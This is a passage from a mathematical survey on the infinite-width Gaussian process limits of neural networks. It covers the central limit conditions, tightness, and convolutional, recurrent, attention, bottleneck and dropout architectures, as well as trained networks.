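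Since $\mathbb{E}[X_1X_2]=\mathbb{E}[m^2]$, the first condition makes $\sqrt n\,m$ tend to 0. Given the drawn distribution, the second moment is $s^2+m^2$. The variance of this quantity is $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2X_2^2]-1$, so the second condition makes the random variance $s^2$ converge to 1. Given the drawn distribution, the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error of the normal approximation by a constant times the absolute third moment divided by $s^3\sqrt n$, and the third condition controls this error.

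For a single sequence that does not change with $n$, Blum and colleagues show that the limit is standard normal if and only if two different terms are uncorrelated and their squares are also uncorrelated. For sequences that change with $n$, the three conditions are sufficient but not necessary. None of them can be weakened much, because for each condition there are sequences that narrowly violate it, satisfy the other two and do not have the standard normal limit. Two of the examples below come from earlier sections.

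| Condition violated | Terms | Limit of the scaled sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\sqrt{1-1/n}\;Y_j+Z/\sqrt n$, with independent standard normal $Y_j$ and one fair sign $Z$ shared by all terms | An equal mixture of normals centred at $1$ and $-1$ |
| 2 | $G\varepsilon_j$, with one standard normal $G$ shared by all terms | A product of two independent normals |
| 3 | The summands, multiplied by $\sqrt n$, of an output with about $c$ incoming connections | Exactly zero with probability $e^{-c/2}$ |

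In the first row, the shared part of each term is only of size $1/\sqrt n$, but the sum contains $n$ copies, which together act like a non-Gaussian bias. In the last row, $\mathbb{E}\lvert X_1\rvert^3$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt n$, and is about $2.1\sqrt n$ when $c=3$.

### Checking the conditions in a network

The variance of the terms $X_j$ in a network is not 1 and changes slightly with the widths, so Matthews and colleagues adapt the theorem to terms whose variance converges to some $\sigma^2$. The second condition then becomes $\mathbb{E}[X_1^2X_2^2]\to\sigma^4$. If $\sigma^2=0$, as for the output at $2x$ minus twice the output at $x$ in a ReLU network without biases, Chebyshev's inequality shows that the sum tends to zero.

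The first condition holds exactly at every width because each $X_j$ contains its own independent, mean-zero weights. The third is mild. In the standard example with two hidden layers and a single input, the absolute third moment of an output term is about 3.7 at width 100 and tends to 3.6 as the width grows, while $\sqrt n$ goes to infinity.

The second condition carries the difficulty. In the same example, $X_j=\widehat W_j\,\phi(z_j^{(2)})$, and given the first layer the two preactivations $z_1^{(2)}$ and $z_2^{(2)}$ are independent with variance $S$. Hence

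$$\mathbb{E}[X_1^2X_2^2]=\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(z_1^{(2)})^2\,\phi(z_2^{(2)})^2\big]=\mathbb{E}[S^2]=1+\frac5{n_1},$$

which is 1.05 at width 100. The excess over 1 is the covariance between units that Hanin has to bound in his induction. Both proofs therefore depend on the same fact, that the squared outputs of two units in a layer become uncorrelated. They differ in what they do with the remaining randomness of the layer. Hanin uses a law of large numbers to show that it averages out, while here the central limit theorem absorbs it.

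For a general network, Matthews and colleagues prove the second condition by induction. Suppose the preactivations in layer $\ell$ converge in distribution to independent Gaussian processes. Because $\phi$ is continuous, the product $\phi(z_1)^2\phi(z_2)^2$ converges in distribution to the same product for the Gaussian limits. Those limits are independent, so the limiting product has expected value $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_1)^2]\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_2)^2]$, as the condition requires. The last step is to show that the expectations converge too.

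The missing ingredient is uniform integrability. A sequence $Y_n$ is uniformly integrable if

$$\sup_n\;\mathbb{E}\big[|Y_n|\,\mathbf 1\{|Y_n|>M\}\big]\to0\quad\text{as }M\to\infty,$$

so that rare, huge values contribute little to the mean at any width. Nobel's variable that equals $n$ with probability $1/n$ fails this test, because its whole mean comes from values above $M$ once $n>M$. If $Y_n$ converges in distribution and is uniformly integrable, its mean converges to the mean of the limit.

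A bound on $\mathbb{E}[Y_n^2]$ that holds for every $n$ is enough. Here $Y_n$ is a product of four unit outputs, so Hölder's inequality bounds $\mathbb{E}[Y_n^2]$ by the eighth moments of single outputs. Those moments stay bounded from layer to layer. Without biases, a preactivation is Gaussian with variance $S$ given the layer below, and therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[z^8]=105\,\mathbb{E}[S^4]\le105\,C_W^4\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_1)^8],$$

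where $z_1$ belongs to the layer below and the inequality is Jensen's. The linear bound on $\phi$ then limits $\mathbb{E}[\phi(z_1)^8]$ by a constant plus a multiple of $\mathbb{E}[z_1^8]$, and the induction continues. A Gaussian bias only adds a constant.

In the standard example, this inequality bounds the eighth moment of a second-layer preactivation by 88,200. The true value at width 100 is about 139, and the limit is 105. The bound is loose, but it does not depend on the width, which is enough for uniform integrability. The same eighth moments are also enough to verify the third condition.

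The theorem of Matthews and colleagues allows the layers to widen at different rates but requires each width to strictly increase along the sequence of networks. Its conclusion still holds if the widths merely tend to infinity, because every subsequence then contains a further subsequence along which all the widths strictly increase. The theorem gives the same limit along each of these further subsequences, so the full sequence converges to it.

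### From lists of inputs to whole functions

The theorem of Matthews and colleagues concerns countable sets of inputs, so it does not control the maximum over a region. The earlier example of a random spike also shows this for continuous functions if the spike is a triangle of height 10 and width $1/n$. The chance that the spike touches any of $m$ fixed inputs is at most $m/n$, so the values at those inputs converge in distribution to those of the function without the spike. The maximum does not converge to that of the function without the spike, because the spike's height stays the same as $n$ grows.

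Tightness excludes such behaviour. A sequence of random continuous functions is tight if, for every $\varepsilon>0$, a single compact set of functions contains each of them with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. On a closed, bounded region, by the Arzelà–Ascoli theorem, this means that, with high probability and uniformly over the widths, the functions stay bounded and take nearby values at nearby inputs. The spike violates the second condition because its slope, $20n$, grows with $n$.

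If the random functions converge in distribution at every finite list of inputs and are tight, then they converge in distribution as whole functions. Every continuous functional of them then also converges in distribution, including the maximum over a closed, bounded region.

Bracale, Favaro and colleagues (2021), in *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks*, prove this for Gaussian weights, a Lipschitz activation function and hidden layers of equal width. They use a criterion of Andrey Kolmogorov and Nikolai Chentsov. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, tightness follows from tightness at one input and a bound

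$$\mathbb{E}|z(x)-z(y)|^p\le H\,\|x-y\|^{d+b}$$

with some $b>0$ and constants that do not depend on the width. The difference $z(x)-z(y)$ contains no bias. Given the layer below, it is Gaussian with variance

$$\frac{C_W}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big(\phi(z_j(x))-\phi(z_j(y))\big)^2\le\frac{C_WM^2}{n}\sum_{j=1}^n\big(z_j(x)-z_j(y)\big)^2,$$

where $M$ is the Lipschitz constant of $\phi$. For $p\ge2$, Jensen's inequality turns this into a bound on the $p$-th moment of the difference in one layer by a constant times the same moment in the layer below. In the first layer that moment is a constant times $\|x-y\|^p$. The criterion is therefore satisfied for any $p>d$. For images with 784 pixels, $p$ must exceed 784, which Gaussian weights allow because all their moments are finite.

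The result covers the whole input space and all units of a layer jointly. It also shows that the limiting functions are locally Hölder continuous with any exponent $\gamma<1$, meaning that their values at nearby inputs $x$ and $y$ differ by at most a constant times $\|x-y\|^\gamma$. Bracale and colleagues leave open whether the exponent can be 1.

In the standard example with one hidden layer, the limiting function is Lipschitz on a circle of inputs of equal length. For a small angle $t$ between two inputs, the ReLU kernel is $1-t^2/2+t^3/(3\pi)$ up to higher-order terms. The derivative of the random function with respect to the angle then has a covariance close to $1-2t/\pi$, as the output of a network of sign units does. By the Kolmogorov–Chentsov criterion, this derivative is continuous and therefore bounded on the circle.

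Hanin proves convergence of whole functions on compact sets under his weaker conditions on the weights and the activation function. He bounds the Lipschitz constant of the network, one layer at a time, by a number that does not depend on the widths. One step of the 2021 version appears to have a gap. The argument requires the differences between points in a layer to be scaled up to length 1, but the lemma describing this set covers only differences multiplied by factors between 0 and 1.

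The theorem does not depend on that step, because the moment method also works under Hanin's assumptions. Rosenthal's inequality replaces the Gaussian formula for the $p$-th moment. The growth condition gives $|\phi(u)-\phi(v)|\le C|u-v|(1+|u|^k+|v|^k)$ for some $k$, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality separates the two factors. On a compact set, every moment of $z(x)-z(y)$ is then at most a constant times the corresponding power of $\|x-y\|$.

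### Which assumptions the proofs need

The table compares the hypotheses. "Moments" is the highest order of weight moment that the proof uses, and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. All the proofs for several hidden layers keep the depth fixed, except that Celli also lets it grow very slowly with the width.

| Proof | Weights | Moments | Activation function | Widths grow | Inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
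| Lee and colleagues, layer by layer | independent, identically distributed | 2 | continuous, finite variance in every layer | one at a time | finite list |
| Matthews and colleagues, exchangeability | Gaussian | 8 | continuous, linear bound | together, at any rates | countable set |
| Bracale and colleagues, conditioning | Gaussian | more than $d$ | Lipschitz | together, all equal | whole input space |
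| Hanin, conditioning | independent, identically distributed | all | no jumps, derivative bounded by a power | together, at any rates | compact region |
| Balasubramanian and Ross, with error bound | independent, rows identically distributed | more than 4 | Lipschitz | together, at any rates | finite list |
| Celli, with error bound | independent, identically distributed | $5\cdot2^{L+1}$ for one input, twice that for several | Lipschitz | together, at any rates | finite list |

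Few error bounds both cover whole functions and allow non-Gaussian weights. Balasubramanian and Ross list seven theorems with explicit bounds for deep networks, including their own. Two allow non-Gaussian weights and two cover whole functions, but only a 2024 theorem by Balasubramanian, Ross and two colleagues does both.

Earlier counterexamples show that some assumptions cannot be dropped. A fixed non-Gaussian output bias always prevents a Gaussian limit, and so does a fixed number of connections per unit. Infinite variance prevents it under the usual scaling. The example of $\psi$ shows that some restriction on the growth of $\phi$ is also necessary if the widths may grow at any rates.

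Convergence in the space of continuous functions requires $\phi$ to be continuous, because a network of sign units has jumps and so is not in that space. For convergence at a finite list of inputs, $\phi$ can have jumps if the limiting variances are positive. A Gaussian variable with positive variance equals a jump point with probability zero, so applying $\phi$ to $z$ still preserves convergence in distribution.

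The exchangeability proof assumes Gaussian weights for convenience, mainly to compute the eighth moment of a preactivation. Rosenthal's inequality would bound this moment for any weights with finite eighth moments.

Even those moments are unnecessary for finite lists of inputs. Suppose that each weight is a draw from a fixed distribution with mean zero and finite variance, divided by the square root of the width, and that $\phi$ is continuous and satisfies the linear bound. If the preactivations in one layer converge in distribution and their variances converge, then $z^2$ is uniformly integrable. The linear bound makes $\phi(z)^2$ uniformly integrable as well, so the variances in the next layer converge.

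The average of $\phi(z_j)^2$ over the layer tends to a constant. To prove this, we truncate $\phi^2$ at a high level. The variance of the truncated average tends to zero because any two units become independent in the limit, and uniform integrability makes the discarded part small. Conditional on the layer below, the Lindeberg condition holds for a similar reason. The next layer therefore becomes Gaussian, and the induction continues however fast the widths grow relative to one another.

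Without the linear bound, finite weight variance does not guarantee a Gaussian limit. If $\phi(u)=u^2$ and the first-layer weights have Student's $t$ distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, the weights have finite variance but $\phi(z)^2$ has infinite mean, so the output is not Gaussian in the limit even with one hidden layer.

Celli's proof for several inputs also requires a nonsingular covariance matrix in the second layer and a nonzero mean of $\phi'$ at the limiting preactivations. These conditions are needed because the theorem measures error by comparing the probabilities of all convex sets. By that measure, the constant $1/n$ is at distance 1 from the constant 0 for every $n$, although $1/n$ converges to 0. Balasubramanian and Ross measure error with Lipschitz test functions and need no such conditions.

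To prove convergence of whole functions, the methods above use moments whose order grows with the number of input coordinates. These moments are unnecessary for networks with one hidden layer. In 1975 Naresh Jain and Michael Marcus proved a central limit theorem for sums of independent random Lipschitz functions. On a bounded region, it requires only that each function's Lipschitz constant have a finite second moment. Hidden unit $j$ contributes the function $\widehat W_j\phi(z_j(x))$. If $\phi$ is Lipschitz with constant $M$, this function has Lipschitz constant at most $M|\widehat W_j|$ times the length of the unit's vector of incoming weights, so finite variances suffice. The proofs in the table do not settle whether the extra moments are necessary for deeper networks.

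## Networks with shared weights, correlated weights or narrow layers

The proofs so far cover fully connected networks, mostly with independent weights. Many real networks reuse weights, start from correlated weights, or contain a layer too narrow for any limit theorem to apply. The central-limit argument still works in most of these cases, but for each architecture we have to identify the sum and the randomness its terms share.

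### Four steps for a new architecture

1. Find the count that goes to infinity, such as the number of units, channels or attention heads.
2. Write a preactivation or output as a sum over that count.
3. List the random quantities that the terms share. Check that the terms are independent with mean zero once we hold those quantities fixed.
4. Ask whether the covariance of the sum, given the shared quantities, converges to a constant.

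If the covariance converges to a constant and no single term dominates, the limit is Gaussian. If the covariance stays random, the limit is a Gaussian mixture, which we can sample by drawing a covariance and then a Gaussian vector with that covariance. In a fully connected network, there is one term per unit, the terms share the layer below, and the covariance is $S$. Sparse networks with a fixed number of connections per unit pass all four steps but violate the condition that no single term dominates.

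| Network | Count that grows | What the terms share | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | channels | the layer below | Gaussian |
| Recurrent | hidden units | earlier products with the same matrix | Gaussian |
| Attention, fixed number of heads | coordinates of each token's vector | random attention scores | Gaussian mixture |
| Attention, many heads | heads as well | the layer below | Gaussian |
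| One layer of fixed width | units in the other layers | the outputs of the narrow layer | Gaussian mixture |
| Random scale for each unit | units | the scales | depends on their distribution |

### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each layer has several channels, and a channel holds one number for every position in the image. The preactivation of channel $i$ at position $\alpha$ is

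$$z^{(\ell+1)}_{i,\alpha}(x)=b_i+\sum_{j=1}^{n}\sum_\beta W_{ij,\beta}\,\phi\big(z^{(\ell)}_{j,\alpha+\beta}(x)\big),$$

where $j$ runs over the $n$ channels below and $\beta$ over the positions that the filter covers. The weight $W_{ij,\beta}$ has variance $C_Wv_\beta/n$, and the fractions $v_\beta$ add up to 1. The weights do not depend on $\alpha$, because the same filter acts at every position.

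The image size and filter size are fixed, so the sum that grows is the one over channels. A channel's preactivations at all positions and all inputs form one vector, which replaces the vector of a unit's values at several inputs used earlier. Its entries are correlated because they come from the same filter, but the multivariate central limit theorem allows any dependence within a vector. Different channels use different filters, so they are independent given the layer below.

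Garriga-Alonso, Rasmussen and Aitchison (2018), in *Deep Convolutional Networks as shallow Gaussian Processes*, make this argument one layer at a time and extend it to residual networks, in which some layers add their input to their output. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*, prove the limit when all channel counts grow together at any rates. They condition on the layer below, as Hanin does, and assume Gaussian weights and a continuous $\phi$ whose derivative grows at most exponentially. Their theorem concerns only convergence in distribution, so it can cover $\phi(u)=e^u$, for which the third-layer variance is infinite at every finite width.

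What happens to the correlations between positions depends on the last layer. Suppose that an image has 100 identical patches, and apply one convolutional layer with the activation function of the standard example. Each channel then has the same preactivation at all 100 positions. For comparison, a locally connected network uses an independent filter at every position, so the 100 preactivations are independent. There are two common ways to compute an output:

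- Flattening gives every position its own output weight. The output variance is 1 in both networks, because the independent output weights cancel all products of different positions.
- Global average pooling averages each channel over positions first. The output variance is 1 with shared filters and $1/\pi+(1-1/\pi)/100\approx0.325$ with separate ones.

Novak and colleagues show that, without pooling, convolutional and locally connected networks have the same Gaussian process at any depth. They also show that a locally connected network has the same process with or without pooling, up to scale, if its unit outputs have mean zero. ReLU outputs have a nonzero mean, which adds a term that produces most of the 0.325.

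For the same reason, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues need only the covariance between matching positions of two images. The kernel for a pair of images then takes about as much computation as running the network once with a single filter per layer. Their kernel for a 32-layer residual network had an error of 0.84% on the MNIST handwritten digits.

In a convolutional network, increasing the number of positions instead of channels does not guarantee a Gaussian output. With a single channel and the image of identical patches, the flattened output is exactly zero in half of all draws of the weights, however large the image is. The output of a locally connected network with one channel becomes Gaussian on this image as the number of positions grows, because its terms (100 in this example) are independent.

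### Recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a sequence and multiplies its hidden state by the same matrix at every step. Take inputs $x_1,x_2,x_3$ that are orthogonal and scaled as in the standard example, and let

$$p_1=Ux_1,\qquad p_{t+1}=\frac{Ux_{t+1}+Wh_t}{\sqrt2},\qquad h_t=\phi(p_t),$$

where $U$ and $W$ are independent Gaussian matrices whose entries have variances $1/n_0$ and $1/n$. The factor $1/\sqrt2$ keeps the variance of each preactivation at 1 in the limit.

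The vector $Wh_1$ is Gaussian given $h_1$. The next product, $Wh_2$, is harder, because $h_2$ was itself computed from $W$. Conditioning on $Wh_1$ solves the problem. Once we know $h_1$ and $Wh_1$, the matrix $W$ is still random in every direction orthogonal to $h_1$, and $h_2$ contains no further information about it. Therefore

$$Wh_2=\frac{h_1\cdot h_2}{\|h_1\|^2}\,Wh_1+\widetilde W h_2^{\perp},$$

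where $h_2^\perp$ is the part of $h_2$ orthogonal to $h_1$, and $\widetilde W$ is a fresh copy of $W$. The fraction is a ratio of two averages over units, so it converges to a constant by the law of large numbers. Here that constant is $1/\pi$. In the limit, each coordinate of $Wh_2$ is $1/\pi$ times the same coordinate of $Wh_1$ plus an independent normal variable of variance $1-1/\pi^2\approx0.90$, so the pair is jointly Gaussian.

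Reusing $W$ changes the kernel, but the distribution is still Gaussian. The preactivations $p_2$ and $p_3$ have correlation $1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$, whereas they would be uncorrelated with a fresh matrix at each step. Applying the same output layer to the hidden state at both steps gives two outputs with correlation 0.402 if the matrix is reused and 0.318 if it is fresh at each step.

Greg Yang, a mathematician then at Microsoft Research, turned this reasoning into a general method called Tensor Programs. A program describes a network as a list of lines, and each line either multiplies a vector by a random matrix or applies a function to one or more vectors coordinate by coordinate. The limiting distribution of a typical coordinate then follows from two rules:

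- Products $Wh$ and $W'h'$ are jointly Gaussian. Their covariance is zero if $W$ and $W'$ are different matrices, and $C_W\,\mathbb{E}[hh']$ if they are the same one. Here $h$ and $h'$ stand for a coordinate of each vector.
- A coordinatewise function acts on the limits as it does on the vectors.

Evaluating a fully connected network at two inputs also uses every matrix twice, and the rules reproduce the ordinary kernel recursion. Yang's main theorem shows that averages over coordinates converge to the values these rules predict. *Quantitative Gaussian-Process Limits of Tensor Programs* (Agazzi, Mosig García and Trevisan, 2026) proves that, for Gaussian weights and Lipschitz functions, the distance between the network and its Gaussian limit is at most a constant times the sum of $1/\sqrt{n}$ over the hidden widths $n$. The proof goes through the program line by line and uses the conditioning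 step above for each product.

### A matrix together with its transpose

The basic language of Tensor Programs contains no transposes, and a small calculation shows why. Let $h$ be the output of a wide layer in the standard example, let $W$ be a square Gaussian matrix with entries of variance $1/n$, and let $g=Wh$. If $W^\top$ were a new matrix, each coordinate of $W^\top g$ would be standard normal in the limit. In fact

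$$(W^\top g)_j=\sum_{i=1}^nW_{ij}\,g_i,$$

and $g_i$ already contains the term $W_{ij}h_j$. Given $h$, each summand therefore has mean $h_j/n$ instead of zero, and the $n$ means add up to $h_j$. The limit of the coordinate is $h_j$ plus an independent standard normal variable. It has mean 0.564 and second moment 2, and it is not Gaussian, because $h_j$ is zero for half of the units and positive for the rest. Step 3 of the procedure catches this failure, since the terms do not have mean zero.

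If we apply a smooth function $F$ to $g$ first, the extra term becomes $h_j\,\mathbb{E}[F'(g)]$. This term matters for training because backpropagation computes gradients by multiplying by the transposes of the network's matrices. In a single backward pass at initialization, $F(g_i)$ is $\phi'(g_i)$ times an independent output weight with mean zero, so the expectation of $F'$ is zero and treating the transpose as a new matrix gives the right answer. After a training step, the output weights depend on the rest of the network, and the extra term may not be zero. Yang's later versions of Tensor Programs allow transposes and include this correction.

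### Attention

Attention layers, the main component of transformers, combine information across the tokens of a sequence. For $s$ tokens with vectors $x_1,\dots,x_s$ of dimension $n$, one attention head computes

$$p_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\,(W^Qx_i)\cdot(W^Kx_j),\qquad y_i=\sum_{j=1}^sA_{ij}\,W^Vx_j,$$

where the weights $A_{i1},\dots,A_{is}$ are positive, add up to 1 and are proportional to $e^{p_{i1}},\dots,e^{p_{is}}$. This normalization is called softmax. The $p_{ij}$ are the attention scores.

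As the dimension $n$ goes to infinity, the number of scores stays at $s^2$. Each score is a sum of $n$ terms with mean zero, divided by $\sqrt n$, so it converges to a normal variable rather than a constant. All $n$ coordinates of $y_i$ use the same scores. *Infinite attention* (Hron, Bahri and colleagues, 2020) points out that both kinds of proof for fully connected networks therefore fail. The exchangeability proof needs the squares of two coordinates to become uncorrelated, and the conditioning proof needs the random covariance to become constant.

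Suppose that the $s$ tokens have uncorrelated vectors whose coordinates have second moment 1. Given the scores, a coordinate of $y_i$ is normal in the limit with variance $V=\sum_jA_{ij}^2$. With two tokens, the fourth moment of the output divided by its squared variance is about 3.12, close to the normal value of 3 because softmax keeps $V$ between $1/2$ and 1. Hron and colleagues also consider replacing softmax by the identity, so that $A_{ij}=p_{ij}$. The ratio is then $3+6/s$, which is 6 for two tokens. Adding a wide layer on top of the attention layer does not make the output normal, because all of the wide layer's summands share $V$.

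There are two ways to recover a Gaussian limit. One is to add more heads. Each head draws its own scores, so averaging over $H$ heads divides the variance of $V$ by $H$. For two tokens and identity attention, the ratio falls from 6 to 3.375 with 8 heads and to 3.03 with 100. Hron and colleagues prove that the output becomes Gaussian when the number of heads and the dimensions go to infinity together, if $\phi$ satisfies the linear bound and the layer below converges to a Gaussian process. The kernel is

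$$K_{ab}(x,x')=\sum_{i,j}\widetilde K_{ij}(x,x')\;\mathbb{E}\big[A_{ai}(x)A_{bj}(x')\big],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are now whole sequences, $a$ and $b$ are token positions, and $\widetilde K$ is the covariance of the vectors entering the layer.

The other way, which Yang proposed, is to divide the scores by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$. Every score then converges to zero by the law of large numbers, and each weight $A_{ij}$ converges to $1/s$, so the layer only averages its tokens. Hron and colleagues avoid this by setting $W^Q=W^K$, which makes a token's score with itself converge to a positive number. If that number is 1 and there are four uncorrelated tokens, each token gives itself a weight of 0.475 and each of the others 0.175. They also prove that no fixed attention weights can reproduce a convolutional kernel, while random scores with the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling can in principle.

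Real transformers have finitely many heads and use the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling. Sakai, Karakida and Imaizumi (2025) prove the limit for this case in *Infinite-Width Limit of a Single Attention Layer*. The scores converge to a Gaussian vector that is independent of the limits of the value vectors $W^Vx_j$, so the limiting output is Gaussian given the scores and a mixture of Gaussians overall. The theorem assumes that the query and key weights do not appear elsewhere in the network and that the vectors entering the layer are bounded functions of Gaussian preactivations, although Sakai et al. say that boundedness is not essential.

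In simulations with four tokens and two heads, the gap between the output's distribution and the predicted mixture shrank steadily as the dimension rose from 16 to 1,024. The prediction was also accurate when the head dimension stayed at 64 and the number of heads grew with $n$, a design that is closer to practice but not covered by the theorem. The theorem applies to one attention layer, and the case of several stacked layers is still open.

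Agazzi and colleagues extend their error bound to attention layers with the $1/n$ scaling, provided the limiting Gaussian variables in the program are linearly independent. With random scores, a linear relation that is exact in the limit may hold only approximately at finite width, and their method for removing redundant variables then fails.

### Narrow layers

If one hidden layer keeps a fixed width $k$ while all the others widen, the part of the network below this bottleneck converges to $k$ independent Gaussian processes. The part above it converges to a Gaussian process that takes $k$ numbers as input. *Wide Neural Networks with Bottlenecks are Deep Gaussian Processes* (Agrawal, Papamarkou and Hinkle, 2020) proves that the whole network converges to the composition of the two, for Gaussian weights and activation functions that satisfy the linear bound.

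Even if the parts above and below the bottleneck each converge at every fixed input, their composition need not converge to the composition of their limits. Suppose the upper part computes $f_n(u)$, which equals 1 if $u=1/n$ and 0 otherwise. Then $f_n(u)\to0$ at every fixed $u$, but if the lower part outputs $1/n$, the composition equals 1 for every $n$. The input to the upper part changes as the lower part widens, so Agrawal and colleagues prove that the upper part converges uniformly over bounded sets of inputs.

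In the standard example, a bottleneck of width $k$ has the same effect as a first hidden layer fixed at width $k$. The fourth moment of the output is therefore $3+15/k$, or 4.5 for $k=10$, and the squares of two outputs have correlation $5/(2k+15)$, which is 0.29 for $k=1$. Adding infinitely wide layers above the bottleneck changes neither number, because they preserve variances. With other weight and bias variances, Agrawal and colleagues find that the dependence between outputs may shrink to zero as depth increases.

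A very deep ReLU network without a bottleneck gives nearly the same output at any two inputs of equal length. In the standard example with a bottleneck, the outputs at two such inputs become proportional as layers are added above the bottleneck. Their ratio is random because it depends on the lengths of the two vectors leaving the bottleneck, so the outputs can still differ. In experiments on three data sets, restricting a hidden layer to a finite width could raise the probability that the model assigned to the data.

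### Orthogonal and low-rank weights

Orthogonal initialization draws $W$ uniformly from all orthogonal $n\times n$ matrices. Each entry has variance $1/n$ and different entries are uncorrelated, but they are dependent, since the squares in every row add up to 1. Multiplying a vector $h$ by $W$ keeps its length and gives it a uniformly random direction. We can therefore write

$$(Wh)_i=\sqrt S\;\frac{G_i}{\|G\|/\sqrt n},\qquad S=\frac{\|h\|^2}{n},$$

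with a standard Gaussian vector $G$. The coordinates share the factor $\|G\|/\sqrt n$, which converges to 1 and has a standard deviation of about 0.07 at width 100. The limit is the same as for independent Gaussian weights.

A low-rank matrix is a product $W=AB$, where $B$ maps $n$ numbers to $r$ and $A$ maps them back to $n$. If the entries of $A$ and $B$ are independent Gaussians with variances $1/r$ and $1/n$, the network in effect has a linear bottleneck of width $r$. Given $h$, the preactivations share the random variance $\|Bh\|^2/r$, which is $S$ times a chi-squared variable with $r$ degrees of freedom, divided by $r$. This variance becomes constant if and only if $r$ goes to infinity. With $S=1$, rank 10 and infinite width, the fourth moment of a preactivation is 3.6, compared with 3 for a Gaussian. Nait Saada and colleagues' general theorem on dependent weights covers both orthogonal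 and low-rank matrices.

### A random scale for each unit

In the 2022 model of Lee and colleagues, let $\lambda_j$ be the random variance shared by the weights leaving hidden unit $j$. With one hidden layer and no biases, the covariance of an output at two inputs, given the hidden layer and the scales, is

$$\sum_{j=1}^n\lambda_j\,\phi(z_j(x))\,\phi(z_j(x')).$$

Every output unit shares this matrix, so the outputs stay dependent if the matrix stays random. The paper compares four distributions for $\lambda_j$, all with $\phi(u)=\max(u,0)$.

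| Distribution of $\lambda_j$ | Units with nonzero scale | Output at one input | Different outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse gamma with mean $2/n$ | all | Gaussian | independent |
| 1 with probability $2/n$, otherwise 0 | Poisson with mean 2 | compound Poisson | dependent |
| Beta with parameters $1/n$ and $1/2$ | all | normal-gamma | dependent |
| $\pi^2U^2/n^2$, with $U$ the absolute value of a Cauchy variable | all | Cauchy | dependent |

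In the inverse gamma case, $\lambda_j$ is $1/n$ times a draw from a fixed distribution with finite mean, so the sum converges to a constant by the law of large numbers. In the other three cases, a few units keep a large scale at any width. Independent Cauchy weights also give a Cauchy output, but without the dependence between outputs.

The difference matters for pruning, which removes units to make a network smaller. If we delete any fixed proportion of the units, starting with those that have the smallest scales, then as the network widens the change in the output tends to zero in the three mixture cases, but not with inverse gamma scales or independent Gaussian weights.

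### Dropout with independent masks

Dropout randomly sets hidden units' outputs to zero during a forward pass. Monte Carlo dropout also does this at prediction time and uses the spread of the outputs as a measure of uncertainty. During prediction the weights are fixed, and only the masks that select the active units are random.

Suppose dropout keeps each unit with probability 0.8 in the standard example with one hidden layer. Given the weights, the output is a sum of independent terms with different distributions and nonzero means, so the Lindeberg version of the central limit theorem applies. For a typical draw of the weights, the output over random masks is approximately normal with mean $0.8f(x)$ and variance $0.8\cdot0.2=0.16$, where $f(x)$ is the output without dropout. Over random weights as well as masks, the variance is 0.8.

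Units in deeper layers depend on each other because they share the dropout masks of the layers below. Given the weights, the correlation between two units in the second layer has a random sign and a typical size of about $\sqrt{6/n}$, or 0.08 at width 1,000. In *Characteristics of Monte Carlo Dropout in Wide Neural Networks* (2020), Sicking, Akila and colleagues show that these correlations vanish as all widths grow together. They prove that, with Gaussian weights drawn once and then held fixed, the distribution of the preactivations over random masks converges to a Gaussian process.

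### Trained networks

Training makes the weights dependent, since every update uses the same data and the current values of all the weights. In some wide networks, the output nevertheless remains Gaussian over random initializations. This happens with the $1/\sqrt n$ scaling and standard normal initial weights, when training stays close to the linear approximation around the starting point. Let $X$ be the list of training inputs, $y$ the vector of their labels, and $k$ the neural tangent kernel. Under gradient descent in continuous time on half the sum of squared errors, the linear approximation has the output

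$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-k(x,X)\,\big(I-e^{-k(X,X)t}\big)\,k(X,X)^{-1}\,\big(f_0(X)-y\big),$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The outputs share the random kernel $k$, which becomes constant as the width grows. In the limit, $f_t(x)$ is therefore a fixed linear combination of jointly Gaussian initial outputs plus a constant.

In the standard example with one hidden layer and one training point $x_1$, the kernel value $k(x_1,x_1)$ is 2. After training for time 1, the linear approximation's output at $x_1$ is normal with mean $0.865y$ and standard deviation 0.135. After long training, its output at an input orthogonal to $x_1$ is normal with mean $0.159y$ and variance 0.924, compared with 0 and 1 before training.

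Mosig García, Agazzi and Trevisan (2025), in *Quantitative convergence of trained single layer neural networks to Gaussian processes*, bound the error for networks with one hidden layer. At any test point, the squared Wasserstein distance between the trained network's output and the Gaussian limit is at most of order $(\log n)/n$. This distance is the smallest mean squared difference achievable by pairing draws from the two distributions. The proof requires that

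- the initial weights are independent standard normal variables,
- the limiting matrix $k(X,X)$ is positive definite,
- $\phi$ and its derivative are bounded and Lipschitz, which excludes ReLU,
- the network is wide enough relative to the data and the smallest eigenvalue of $k(X,X)$.

The bound tends to zero for training times that grow like any power of the width, but not uniformly over all times. Mosig García and colleagues expect the result to hold for ReLU too, and list similar bounds for deep networks and other architectures as open problems. Earlier work proved convergence for deep networks in the same nearly linear regime, but without a rate.

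These results do not cover networks whose hidden units change substantially during training. Sicking and colleagues suggest that their Gaussian limit under dropout should also hold in the nearly linear regime, but they only sketch the argument. In their experiments with practical training, many preactivations were not Gaussian. They trained a network with seven hidden layers of width 1,000 to classify images of clothing, then ran 30,000 forward passes with random dropout masks on a fixed image. In the last hidden layer, about 40% of the preactivations were Gaussian, 40% were skewed and 20% had roughly exponential tails. Before training, the preactivations they examined were clearly Gaussian.

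Sicking and colleagues attribute the change to correlations, which they illustrate with a sum $\sum_{i=1}^nX_iY_i$, where $X_i=c\,u_0+(1-c)\,u_i$ and $Y_i=c\,v_0+(1-c)\,v_i$ with independent standard normal $u_i$ and $v_i$. The part shared by all terms, $c^2n\,u_0v_0$, grows like $n$, while the independent part grows like $\sqrt n$. Even with $c=0.1$, the two parts are equally large at $n=6{,}561$ and the shared part dominates beyond that, so adding terms makes the sum less Gaussian. When they shuffled the trained weight matrices, the network behaved much like an untrained one, which suggests that the dependence between trained weights, rather than the distribution of individual weights, produced the non-Gaussian preactivations.

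## How large the error is at finite width and depth

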